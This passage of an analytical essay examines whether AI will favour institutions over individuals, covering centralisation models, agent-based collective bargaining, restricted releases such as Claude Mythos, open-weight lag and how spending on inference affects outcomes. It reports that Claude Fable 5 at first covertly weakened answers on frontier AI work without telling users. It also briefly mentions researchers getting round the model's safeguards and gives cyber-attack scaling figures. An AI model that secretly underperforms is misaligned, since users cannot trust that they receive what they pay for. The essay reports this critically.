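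Companies have an advantage here because profit is easier to state and measure than what makes a good life. This supports Kulveit's fourth premise for decisions such as which job to take or where to live. The advantage matters much less in a dispute over a bill, where the customer can explain what she wants in a sentence.

### How large organisations lose information

A company with 50,000 employees acts on only a little of what those employees know. A call-centre worker may notice that the same fee confuses every caller. She tells her supervisor, who mentions it in a monthly report, which somebody else turns into one line on a dashboard. If each of five layers of management passes on 80% of what matters, only about a third of it reaches the top.

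Customers sometimes benefit when a company's employees give different answers. Someone who is refused a refund can ring again and may reach a more generous employee, and head office may never find out. A company whose AI agents all shared one record and one policy would give the same answer to both calls. It would also find out sooner that a particular argument was winning refunds.

In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that much of what goes into a good decision is known only to the person on the spot, who cannot pass it all on to a planner. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether this would still hold if AI could do all the cognitive work that people do.

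The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Whoever owns a café has something to fall back on if the parties fail to agree, and so has more reason to put effort into it. Two numbers determine which ownership arrangement works better. λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α is the fraction of her effort's value that she could still get by running her own café without headquarters.

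The model divides the proceeds according to what each party adds to every group it could join. A manager's incentive to make an effort then includes a term of λ/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. The rest of her incentive is the same either way, and headquarters always tries harder when it is the owner. Central ownership is therefore sure to produce more when λ/6 is larger than 1/6 + α/2, or, multiplying by six, when

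λ > 1 + 3α

For instance, if a manager could get 20% of the value on her own, joint direction has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

Hayek's point applies when only the manager knows her neighbourhood's tastes. The ovens are no use without her knowledge, so the business does better if she owns them than if headquarters does. AI could change this by turning what she knows into data. Sales records can show what the neighbourhood buys, and a model can learn from transcripts how skilled staff deal with customers. Once headquarters can copy her knowledge, the condition above applies again.

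Headquarters must also be able to process all this information. With *N* cafés, of which it can handle only *K*, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and the same 20%, joint direction has to make a manager's effort more than 4.8 times as valuable if headquarters can handle 25 of the cafés. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, the figure drops to 1.2.

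These formulas show which arrangement produces the most in total, but not how much of the gain customers would get. In the model, managers can team up with headquarters but never with each other. This assumption may fit a chain of cafés, but it rules out the possibility that AI would let people cooperate without a headquarters, which Kulveit's critics hope for.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralisation in American retail. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the company had "removed the decision-making process from the store level". From 1987 Walmart linked its shops to head office by satellite, and central managers decided what each shop stocked. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 but only about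 a quarter by 2017. Almost all of this happened before modern AI, and big chains had other advantages, such as cheaper supplies. These examples show that better information technology can go with centralisation, but not how much of it the technology caused.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces in the other direction. AI still does worse in rare situations with little data, local decisions are faster when milliseconds count, and laws may require a human to decide. If headquarters' knowledge becomes easy to copy, a local manager could also use it to run her café independently. The two also cite studies in which groups of AI agents often did no better than one good agent. This weakens part of Kulveit's fifth premise, because a thousand copies of a model may cooperate poorly even if they share a goal. A company could avoid this problem by giving a single agent more information.

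### Agents that let individuals combine

If AI makes coordination cheaper inside companies, it could also make it cheaper among individuals. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) bases a political proposal on this possibility. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that a polluter and its neighbours could agree on a price for the pollution without regulation if bargaining were cheap and easy. In practice they rarely do, because finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the agreement costs too much.

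Krier expects agents to cut these costs from thousands of dollars to pennies. In one of his examples, a factory plans to increase its emissions. The agents of 10,000 residents immediately find each other, form a coalition and name a joint price for accepting the pollution. A single resident of a poor neighbourhood has little bargaining power, but the coalition would bargain like a union.

Anyone whose agreement is essential can hold out for an absurd sum. For homeowners facing a developer, Krier proposes a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone gets the same price. He argues that owners would have no reason to exaggerate, since a higher figure wouldn't increase their own payment and might prevent the deal. That may not be true of the owner with the highest figure, if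 that figure sets everyone's price. Krier's second safeguard, a fee that rises with the amount an owner claims, would help here. Someone who valued their home at $10 million to block a development would have to pay tax on $10 million.

To deal with unequal budgets, he suggests that governments pay for a basic agent for people on low incomes, much as they pay for public defenders, or give everyone a computing allowance. This would ensure that everyone could take part, but a wealthy opponent could still buy a better agent. A reader on the Cosmos Institute website, which published the essay, objected that a world of contracts for everything might still favour the rich, and that agents might differ in intelligence much more than people do.

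The result also depends on who has which rights at the start. The factory must pay residents if they have a right to clean air, but they must pay the factory if it has a right to pollute. Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer who needs money now may sell such a right cheaply. Krier leaves the starting rights to existing law and democratic politics, and relies on the state to enforce the bargains.

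Some of this is now a research programme. Obadia (2026) sets out a plan for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to develop agents that can mobilise people, negotiate for them and verify that others keep their word. But easier negotiation doesn't guarantee more agreement. Hadfield and Koh note that you can often do better by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than you are. The choice of human negotiators is limited, but people might set their agents to be as stubborn as they like. If both sides do this, they could lose deals that would have benefited both.

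David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, is unsure which effect would be stronger. He asks whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes more intelligent together. He imagines neighbouring states in an arms race, each advised by a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to make threats they couldn't take back.

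### Ten thousand customers with a $50 grievance

An invented example shows what individuals' agents would have to do. A phone company wrongly charges 10,000 customers $50 each. Before AI, a customer needs two hours to claim the money back, values that time at $40, and has an 80% chance of success. Her expected refund is also $40, so on average she gains nothing by claiming, and the company keeps almost all of the $500,000.

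Now suppose everyone has an assistant that runs on the same model as the company's AI. Filing a claim costs $2, and 6,000 customers file one. If the company handles these claims as it did before, it pays out $240,000. It could instead spend $50,000 to have its AI study the contract, the billing records and past rulings, and use the resulting defence in every case. If this cuts customers' chance of success to 30%, the company pays $90,000 in refunds and saves $100,000 after paying for the defence.

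No customer would spend anything like that to recover $50. The company would because it has half a million dollars at stake in a single question, not because it is richer. A billionaire with the same $50 complaint wouldn't spend it either.

Customers can match this only by sharing the cost. Suppose the 6,000 claimants pay for one joint case that costs $60,000 and has a 60% chance of success.

| Situation | Chance of success | Cost to each claimant | Expected gain for each claimant | Company's expected cost |
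|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 separate claims, company unprepared | 80% | $2 | $38 | $240,000 |
| 6,000 separate claims, company builds one defence | 30% | $2 | $13 | $140,000 |
| 6,000 claimants share one case | 60% | $10 | $20 | $230,000 |
| All 10,000 share one case | 60% | $6 | $24 | $350,000 |

The joint case wins back some of what the customers lost when the company responded. But they have to find each other to bring it, and each customer knows only about her own bill. The company has a list of everyone it overcharged. The customers' assistants may also come from rival suppliers. *The Coasean Singularity*, an economics chapter on markets with AI agents, emphasises that results will depend on whether agents can work across platforms or only within one.

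Customers also have a reason to let others pay. If a win forces the company to refund everyone, the 4,000 who stayed out get their money back without spending $10. Agents could limit refunds to members where the law allows it, and make each pledge conditional on enough other people joining. Human organisers can do both too, but for $50 a customer it is seldom worth their time.

The company can also try to break up the group. With fewer than about 3,530 members, the joint case costs each member so much that they would do better with separate claims. So the company offers $21 to the first 2,500 people who settle, and they prefer this to the $20 they expect to gain from the joint case. The other 3,500 would have to pay about $17 each for the joint case, so they go back to claiming separately. The company pays $52,500 in settlements and expects to pay another $52,500 in refunds, instead of the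 $180,000 it expected to pay the whole group. The average claimant's gain drops from $20 to about $16.

Every assistant in this story is loyal and gives its user good advice. The group breaks up because its members never committed to staying in it. They could agree at the start that nobody will settle alone, and AI might make such promises easier to trust. Hadfield and Koh describe theoretical work in which agents can read each other's code before they act. An agent can then choose to cooperate only with agents whose code shows that they will cooperate in return, so even strangers who will never meet again can cooperate. People can't inspect human representatives this way. The customers would still need courts that enforce the agreement, and a contract with the phone company that doesn't forbid joint claims.

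Overcharged customers are easy to unite because they all want the same thing, but people who live near Krier's factory may disagree. Some work there and want it to expand, while others have children with asthma. Their agents could quickly discover the disagreement and put a price on each side, but a price reflects what people can afford as well as how much they care. Krier would settle questions of basic community values by giving each person an equal vote, so even his proposal needs the kind of public institution that Kulveit thinks personal assistants cannot replace.

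## Whether individuals can get the same models as institutions

The phone company in that example ran the same model as its customers. In late 2026 this is realistic for most disputes between people and companies, because both buy from the same few suppliers, often at the same list prices. But laboratories keep some models to themselves and release others only to organisations they choose. They also charge more for their best public models and restrict what customers can do with them.

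### Models that stay inside laboratories

A laboratory can use a new model before anyone outside has heard of it, so its lead is hard to measure. Some unreleased systems are publicly known, such as Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician", dated May 2026, which Epoch AI lists as unreleased.

Staff at AI laboratories may also be able to do more than the public with essentially the same model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected organisations. Anthropic reported that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Members of the public who asked Fable 5 about biology or chemistry usually got an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic feared that the new one could help someone design a dangerous virus.

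Fable 5 notified users when it handed a biology question to the older model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that at first Fable 5 gave no such notice when it deliberately weakened its answers to requests for help with cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic, and after researchers protested, it apologised and made the limit visible. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was still using its top model for such research while hindering others, which he said would increase the imbalance of power. Few people ask for this kind of help, but the episode showed that customers can't easily tell whether they are getting the full model they pay for.

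Governments also get some models early. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised US government partners expanded pre-release access, for testing, to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. This resembles part of what Zuckerberg proposed.

Neither an ordinary insurer nor the patients it covers can use a model that an AI laboratory hasn't released. These models therefore add much more to the power of AI laboratories and the governments they work with than to the power of institutions in general.

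### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model. By June the programme had grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

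Anthropic restricted Mythos because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (quoted in Willison, 2026). It expected other models to gain such abilities soon and wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. In a later test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

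This is a good reason for a delay, even for people who didn't get the model. They use the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else, and criminals could have attacked them before the software companies fixed the flaws. The danger continued after Mythos. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

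The restriction also gave the partners only a limited advantage over their customers, because Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview for defensive security. The model was general-purpose and could have helped a bank with other work, but a bank that used it as intended got safer software and no extra help in disputes with account holders.

The public waited nine weeks for a model of the same class, Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but differs in its classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to distil the model's abilities into a rival model. Anthropic found that the classifiers intervened in less than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

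Someone contesting a bill or a rent increase would therefore seldom notice the difference, but a volunteer who maintains a charity's website would notice it more. A bank in the programme can use Mythos 5 to attack the bank's own systems and find weaknesses. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on such tasks. Anthropic planned to let more cybersecurity organisations apply for access. Axios notes that OpenAI also reserves unrestricted versions of its models with strong cyber abilities for vetted researchers, companies and government partners.

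Three days after the launch, the public lost access to Fable 5. Amazon researchers had found a way round some of its safeguards, and on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. In its own tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June, and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July. To satisfy the government, Anthropic had added a stricter classifier, which also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

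Organisations lost access too, but some got it back sooner. A company with several suppliers and its own engineers could also switch to another model more easily than someone who had built up months of notes and instructions in one assistant.

### Prices and custom training

OpenAI's current models show how suppliers divide the public market. It released GPT-6.2 Astra for demanding work and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday use on 17 November 2026. Software developers pay four times as much per token for Astra, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Suppose a patient's appeal requires a model to read 200,000 tokens of medical records and policy documents and to produce 20,000 tokens of reasoning and text. At list prices, one attempt would cost this much:

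| Model | Price per million tokens read / produced | Cost of one appeal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.60 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $2.40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $3.00 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (selected organisations only) | $25 / $125 | $7.50 |

If the treatment costs $2,000, the extra $1.80 for Astra is trivial. The price of the best public model is a barrier for people who can't pay at all and for anyone who wants to run it hundreds of times. Not knowing that a better model exists is also a barrier.

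Most people pay a flat subscription instead, and suppliers can limit what it includes when they are short of computing capacity. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, customers who paid by use had full access from the first day. Anthropic planned to remove the model from flat-rate plans after two weeks and charge those subscribers separately for it until it had more capacity. Companies that paid a fixed price per employee were also due to lose it, so access depended on the type of contract rather than on whether the customer was an individual or a company.

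Customers who pay more can also get faster responses. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists a fast mode at twice the standard price and a faster one at three times, rising to six times in March 2027. Speed matters little to a patient who has a month to appeal, but it could decide who gets a flat that goes to the first suitable applicant.

In fine-tuning, a customer trains an existing model further on their own examples. TrustList reports that OpenAI doesn't offer this for Astra, so neither an insurer nor a patient can train it on past disputes. Both could fine-tune a model they had downloaded, but this would help the insurer more, because it has records of thousands of appeals and their outcomes, while the patient has only one appeal, which is still undecided.

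### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. If such models were as good as the best closed ones, laboratories could no longer decide who gets the best models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the gap. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of general ability.

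On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind closed models. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September, while the newest closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

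Other estimates of the lag are somewhat higher. Epoch AI found an average of four months for the first part of 2026. CAISI, a US government testing centre, judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In cybersecurity, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* used a later model, GLM-5.3, and a different index.

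All these figures compare models that the public can get or testers could examine, so the lag behind the laboratories' best internal models is probably longer, as Raschka points out. Test scores can also overstate the abilities of open-weight models if developers tune them for the tests. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and the earlier Kimi K3, can do many of the programming and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

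A lag of a few months also limits how long a company can keep an ability scarce by restricting a model's release. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well at breaking into three simulated computer networks. Anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro five months after Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected partners. Anthropic had expected something like this, so it described the restriction as a way to gain time.

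### What it takes to run one

Being allowed to download a model is of little use to someone whose computer can't hold it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to the chipmaker AMD (2026), which tested the model on eight of its data-centre processors. The Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so a person would need nearly 50 of them just to hold the model. Hobbyists who have priced a home cluster for it estimate that one would cost about $100,000.

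Smaller models can run on consumer hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier (quoted in the Longterm Wiki). Epoch warned that the real lag might be longer, because small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests. In November 2026 Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B, which has about a hundredth as many parameters as Kimi K3, on his laptop.

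A person with neither kind of hardware can pay to use an open-weight model on someone else's. Any company with enough computers can host such a model, so customers can leave a host that raises its prices or changes its terms. They still depend on some host having spare capacity. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot released the weights soon afterwards, which let other companies meet some of the demand.

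### The personal computer as a precedent

In the 1960s computers were large machines that belonged to institutions, and individuals used them through terminals. Within about two decades people had their own. In *How AI’s future will echo the rise of the PC*, published by the Brookings Institution, the public policy scholar Ahn (2026) expects AI to go the same way. Phones and laptops increasingly contain chips designed to run AI models, and small models are improving. He accepts that large companies will go on training the core models, but expects much of the everyday running of AI to move onto people's own devices, together with the personal data that adapts it to its user.

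The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, argues in *All Watched Over* (2026) that AI systems are growing larger and moving into ever bigger data centres because they improve with more computing power, data and electricity. In the 1970s, by contrast, hobbyists who wanted to free computing from large institutions could count on machines becoming smaller and cheaper. Barak worries that the few organisations able to afford these AI systems could capture all the economic value they create.

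Both trends are real, because Ahn and Barak are describing different models. Over time, a given level of ability becomes available on smaller machines. The investor Tunguz notes that it took 23 months for a free Google model that runs on a phone to match GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. He compares scores on a test of short programming exercises, so the result may not hold for harder work. Meanwhile, the best models have moved much further ahead, and even the best open-weight ones no longer fit on a home computer.

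Whether the precedent is reassuring depends on what people want the AI for. A personal computer didn't have to match a bank's mainframe to be useful for adding up a household budget. An AI model on a phone could likewise explain a contract or fill in a form without being the best available. But when the user is bargaining with a company, the company's model matters too, and two years is a large gap. Personal computers also did not stop big retailers from using their own computers to centralise decisions and take most of the market.

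Barak doesn't think centralisation is inevitable. He wants legislators and institutions to weigh efficiency and safety against people's autonomy, and he warns that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away freedoms. That worry is reasonable if restrictions like those on Mythos become permanent or spread to ordinary subjects. The nine-week delay before Fable 5 is weak evidence that this is happening, since most of the model's abilities then went on general sale.

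### What the proposed remedies would equalise

Open weights most directly address a laboratory's power to choose its customers. When Fable 5 disappeared in June, people who had downloaded other models could keep using them. Releasing weights gives everyone the same starting model and the right to modify it but, as Sharp and colleagues point out, not the hardware, engineers or records needed to make equal use of it. The lag of several months would also remain unless the leading laboratories released their newest models too.

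Releasing model weights openly would also remove the protection that restricted releases offer, because users can strip out a downloaded model's safeguards and no one can recall the model. The AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, its head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals. The case for openness is stronger for models whose abilities are already widespread than for the first model that can do something dangerous.

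Public compute is meant to solve the hardware problem. Goodman notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. She proposes that companies building data centres set aside "civic compute credits" for non-profit organisations, local governments and schools, as American cable companies had to reserve channels for public use. She also suggests rules that prohibit discrimination between customers and require disclosure of who gets capacity and at what price. Existing public schemes, such as New York's Empire AI, mostly serve researchers.

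With such credits, a tenants' association could run a large open-weight model on all its members' cases without depending on a company's willingness to host it. Individuals would benefit mainly through organisations like this. Owners of closed models could still withhold them, and a landlord could still buy more computing capacity than the association received.

A guaranteed baseline assistant would help people who have no usable assistant at all. Sharp and colleagues discuss this as "universal basic agency", the idea that justice requires everyone to have an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people have better ones or more of them. A government could supply the agent itself or subsidise private ones. At the prices above, $5 a month would pay for eight appeals on GPT-6.2 Sol or two on Astra. Providing this to 260 million American adults would cost $15.6 billion a year, before any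 discount.

The choice of baseline would matter as much as the budget. If a law named a particular model, the guarantee would be out of date within months. The law could instead require the public assistant to stay within, say, six months of the best model on general sale. That would keep the gap from widening, but the government would have to keep testing models and changing suppliers. Sharp and colleagues warn that relying on a single provider could lock the public in and weaken competition. Approving several assistants would reduce that risk and give people an alternative if one supplier had to withdraw its model suddenly, as Anthropic did in June.

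## What outspending buys when both sides have the same model

Even if the law guaranteed every patient an assistant that ran the best public model, an insurer could run the same model a hundred times as much on the same appeal. The benefit would depend partly on what Karpathy called dynamic range, or how much results improve with more spending. It would also depend on how much the patient spent in reply, and whether the insurer thought the hundredth run was worth paying for.

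### Turning money into performance

The simplest way to spend more on a finished model is to let it work for longer. An agent with a small budget might read a patient's records once and write the appeal. With a larger budget, it can check each claim against the records and redo any part it got wrong. Very long runs also need a way round the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), agents replaced earlier work with a summary whenever it passed 130,000 tokens.

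A user can also pay for many attempts and keep the best. If one attempt has a 20% chance of finding the winning argument, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of finding it at least once. The gain is smaller in practice, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and someone still has to recognise the good attempt. That is harder with a patient's appeal letter than with code, because the patient can't test the letter before sending it.

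McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Scores rose by 25.2 percentage points when the models learned after each answer whether it was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. Even the lower figure overstates the gain, because it counts a question as solved if any of the submitted answers was correct. In a small pilot, a model that picked among the answers recovered much of the lost gain on some tests.

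This method is hard to apply to bargaining. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that negotiation lacks the built-in check that maths and code have. A company can build a rough check from its records of past negotiations, but a customer has no such records.

Several copies of a model can also divide up a job, for instance by reading different parts of a large file. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading a fixed budget over parallel attempts worked best on questions a model could answer from what it knew. It worked worst on tasks where the agent had to act step by step in a computer system, presumably because every copy had to repeat the groundwork.

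### How success rises with the budget

McFadyen and colleagues gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, larger token budgets than test designers usually allow, and tracked how many tasks each model had solved as it used more tokens. The table compares the usual budget (or the top of the usual range) with the largest one they tried.

| Test | Usual budget in tokens | Largest budget in tokens | Average gain in points |
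|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two programming tests already had large budgets, and the experiment less than doubled them, so the small gains there aren't surprising. HealthBench is stronger evidence that extra spending helps little, because a budget 625 times as large added almost nothing, and all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues caution that other ways of using the tokens might have helped more. Still, HealthBench is the closest of these tests to what most people ask an assistant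 for, and its results suggest that a rich patient wouldn't get much better medical advice than a poor one with the same model.

Cybersecurity is very different. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models it tested could succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they could do the same on tasks of about 14 hours. In an earlier analysis, AISI found that success on its cyber tests rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. Going from $1 to $2 then helps as much as going from $500 to $1,000, so each extra dollar helps less than the one before, even though success keeps rising.

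In AISI's tests, one attempt with Claude Mythos and 100 million tokens cost $12,500. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) concludes from these tests that, to protect a system, its owner must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them: "You win by paying more." This requires performance to keep improving as more tokens are spent. McFadyen and colleagues later found that a newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off within 100 million tokens on a simulated company network, after completing most but not all of the 32 steps.

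AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes, as in programming, hacking and mathematics. The gains may be smaller where feedback is missing, late or unreliable, as it is in most disputes between a person and a company. An insurer's AI, for example, usually gets no feedback on whether its argument worked until the case is over.

More computing can also be wasted. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models in four fields and found that longer runs generally helped at first, then stopped helping or made results worse. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes agents assigned to train other models. On school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token budget, and the remaining roughly 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder problems, the agents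 used the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy and did not find a better one. A company could likewise spend a lot of money refining a weak line of argument.

AISI found that newer models get more out of extra computing than older ones do, so the advantage of an expensive run over a cheap run of the same model has been growing on its cyber tests. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that rapid growth in the computing used to run models would make open-weight models somewhat less important, because users would still have to pay to run them.

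### An agent that simulates its opponent

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a model against another negotiator, whereas all the tests above set it against a task. In the main game, a seller has an item that cost 43 to make and a buyer can pay up to 63. Neither knows the other's figure. They have up to ten turns to agree on a price, and if they fail, both get nothing. The same pair then plays again, and each side remembers the earlier rounds.

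One side gets extra computing, which it uses before every message:

1. It thinks of several strategies, usually five, and drafts a message for each.
2. A second model reads the earlier rounds and plays the part of the opponent.
3. For each draft, the two models play out the rest of the negotiation.
4. The agent sends the draft that led to the best simulated result.

Liu and colleagues varied the number of drafts. They report token counts as logarithms, which the table converts to ordinary numbers. The table also shows the gain in reward, on their own scale, for agents that ran on Google's Gemini.

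| Drafts for each message | Tokens used | Gain over no simulation |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 25,000 | – |
| 2 | 149,000 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 278,000 | 12.1 |
| 6 | 543,000 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 627,000 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 707,000 | 12.7 |

Spending 11 times as much as the basic agent produced nearly all of the improvement, and spending 29 times as much produced no further gain that the experiment could detect. The margins of error are wide, and agents using the Llama model kept improving a little up to ten drafts. But if ordinary bargaining follows this pattern, individuals can afford most of the available improvement. At GPT-6.2 Sol's list prices, 278,000 tokens cost less than $3.

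How the agent used its budget also mattered. With Alibaba's Qwen3 as the buyer, simulation raised the reward by 10.0, while letting the model think for longer lowered it by 0.4. Asking a model to imagine all the negotiations within one long answer usually helped less than running them with a separate opponent.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reached a less encouraging result. In its experiments, agents that knew their partner's preferences described them accurately but did not reliably get better deals. They tended to accommodate what the partner wanted without demanding something in return. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues' agents could try several plans and compare the results, so they didn't have to turn what they knew into a plan.

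The method favours companies in one respect, because the simulated opponent became more accurate as the record of earlier rounds grew. A phone company negotiates with thousands of customers whose assistants run on a few public models, while each customer may negotiate with the company once in two years. The company could even rent those models and practise against them before any customer called.

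Liu and colleagues also ran a game in which two agents trade resources they value differently. Their combined gain was highest when both used simulation. Extra computing on both sides can therefore help them find deals that benefit both, which doesn't happen when a court has to choose one winner.

### A formula for contests

For disputes with one winner, economists use a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's spending into its chance of winning. The most common version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. If one side spends *x* and the other spends *y*, the first side's chance is

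p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent *r* measures how strongly spending affects the result. If *r* is 0, spending makes no difference and each side wins half the time. If *r* is 1, a side that accounts for two-thirds of the total spending wins two-thirds of the time, as in a raffle where every dollar buys one ticket. The table gives the bigger spender's chance of winning.

| Value of *r* | Spends twice as much | Spends 10 times as much | Spends 100 times as much |
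|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 76% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 56% | 61% |

A hundredfold advantage is thus nearly decisive at *r* = 1 and fairly modest at *r* = 0.1. Much of the disagreement between Karpathy and Kulveit could be about which of these values is closer to the truth for the disputes they have in mind.

The basic formula assumes that the two sides have equally good cases. Suppose a patient's case is so strong that she would win 90% of the time if both sides spent the same. This multiplies her *x^r* by nine. A strong case protects her well against a much larger budget only when spending has little effect on the outcome, which means a low *r*. If the insurer spends 100 times as much as she does, she wins 85% of the time at *r* = 0.1, 47% at *r* = 0.5 and 8% at *r* = 1.

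### Evidence from board games

Board games provide some of the few measurements of *r* for AI systems. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 small agents to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens and try to connect opposite sides of a board. He used boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and varied the amount of training computation by changing the neural network's depth and width and the length of training. Each pair of agents then played 1,024 matches.

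An agent with twice its opponent's computing won about two-thirds of the games, until agents approached perfect play. The formula gives exactly two-thirds at *r* = 1. In Jones's simple model of why this might happen, each player draws as many random numbers as its computing allows, and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times out of three. The numbers could stand for ideas about how to play. Jones treats the model's agreement with the results as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

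Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, fitted a formula equivalent to the contest success function to two more games, Connect Four and Pentago. They found an exponent of 0.55 for training compute in both, so an agent with twice the compute wins about 59% of the time. They also calculated that an exponent of about 1.3 fits Jones's Hex data better than 1 does, which would raise that win rate to 71%. They don't know why Hex differs, but it could be because of the games themselves or because Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider.

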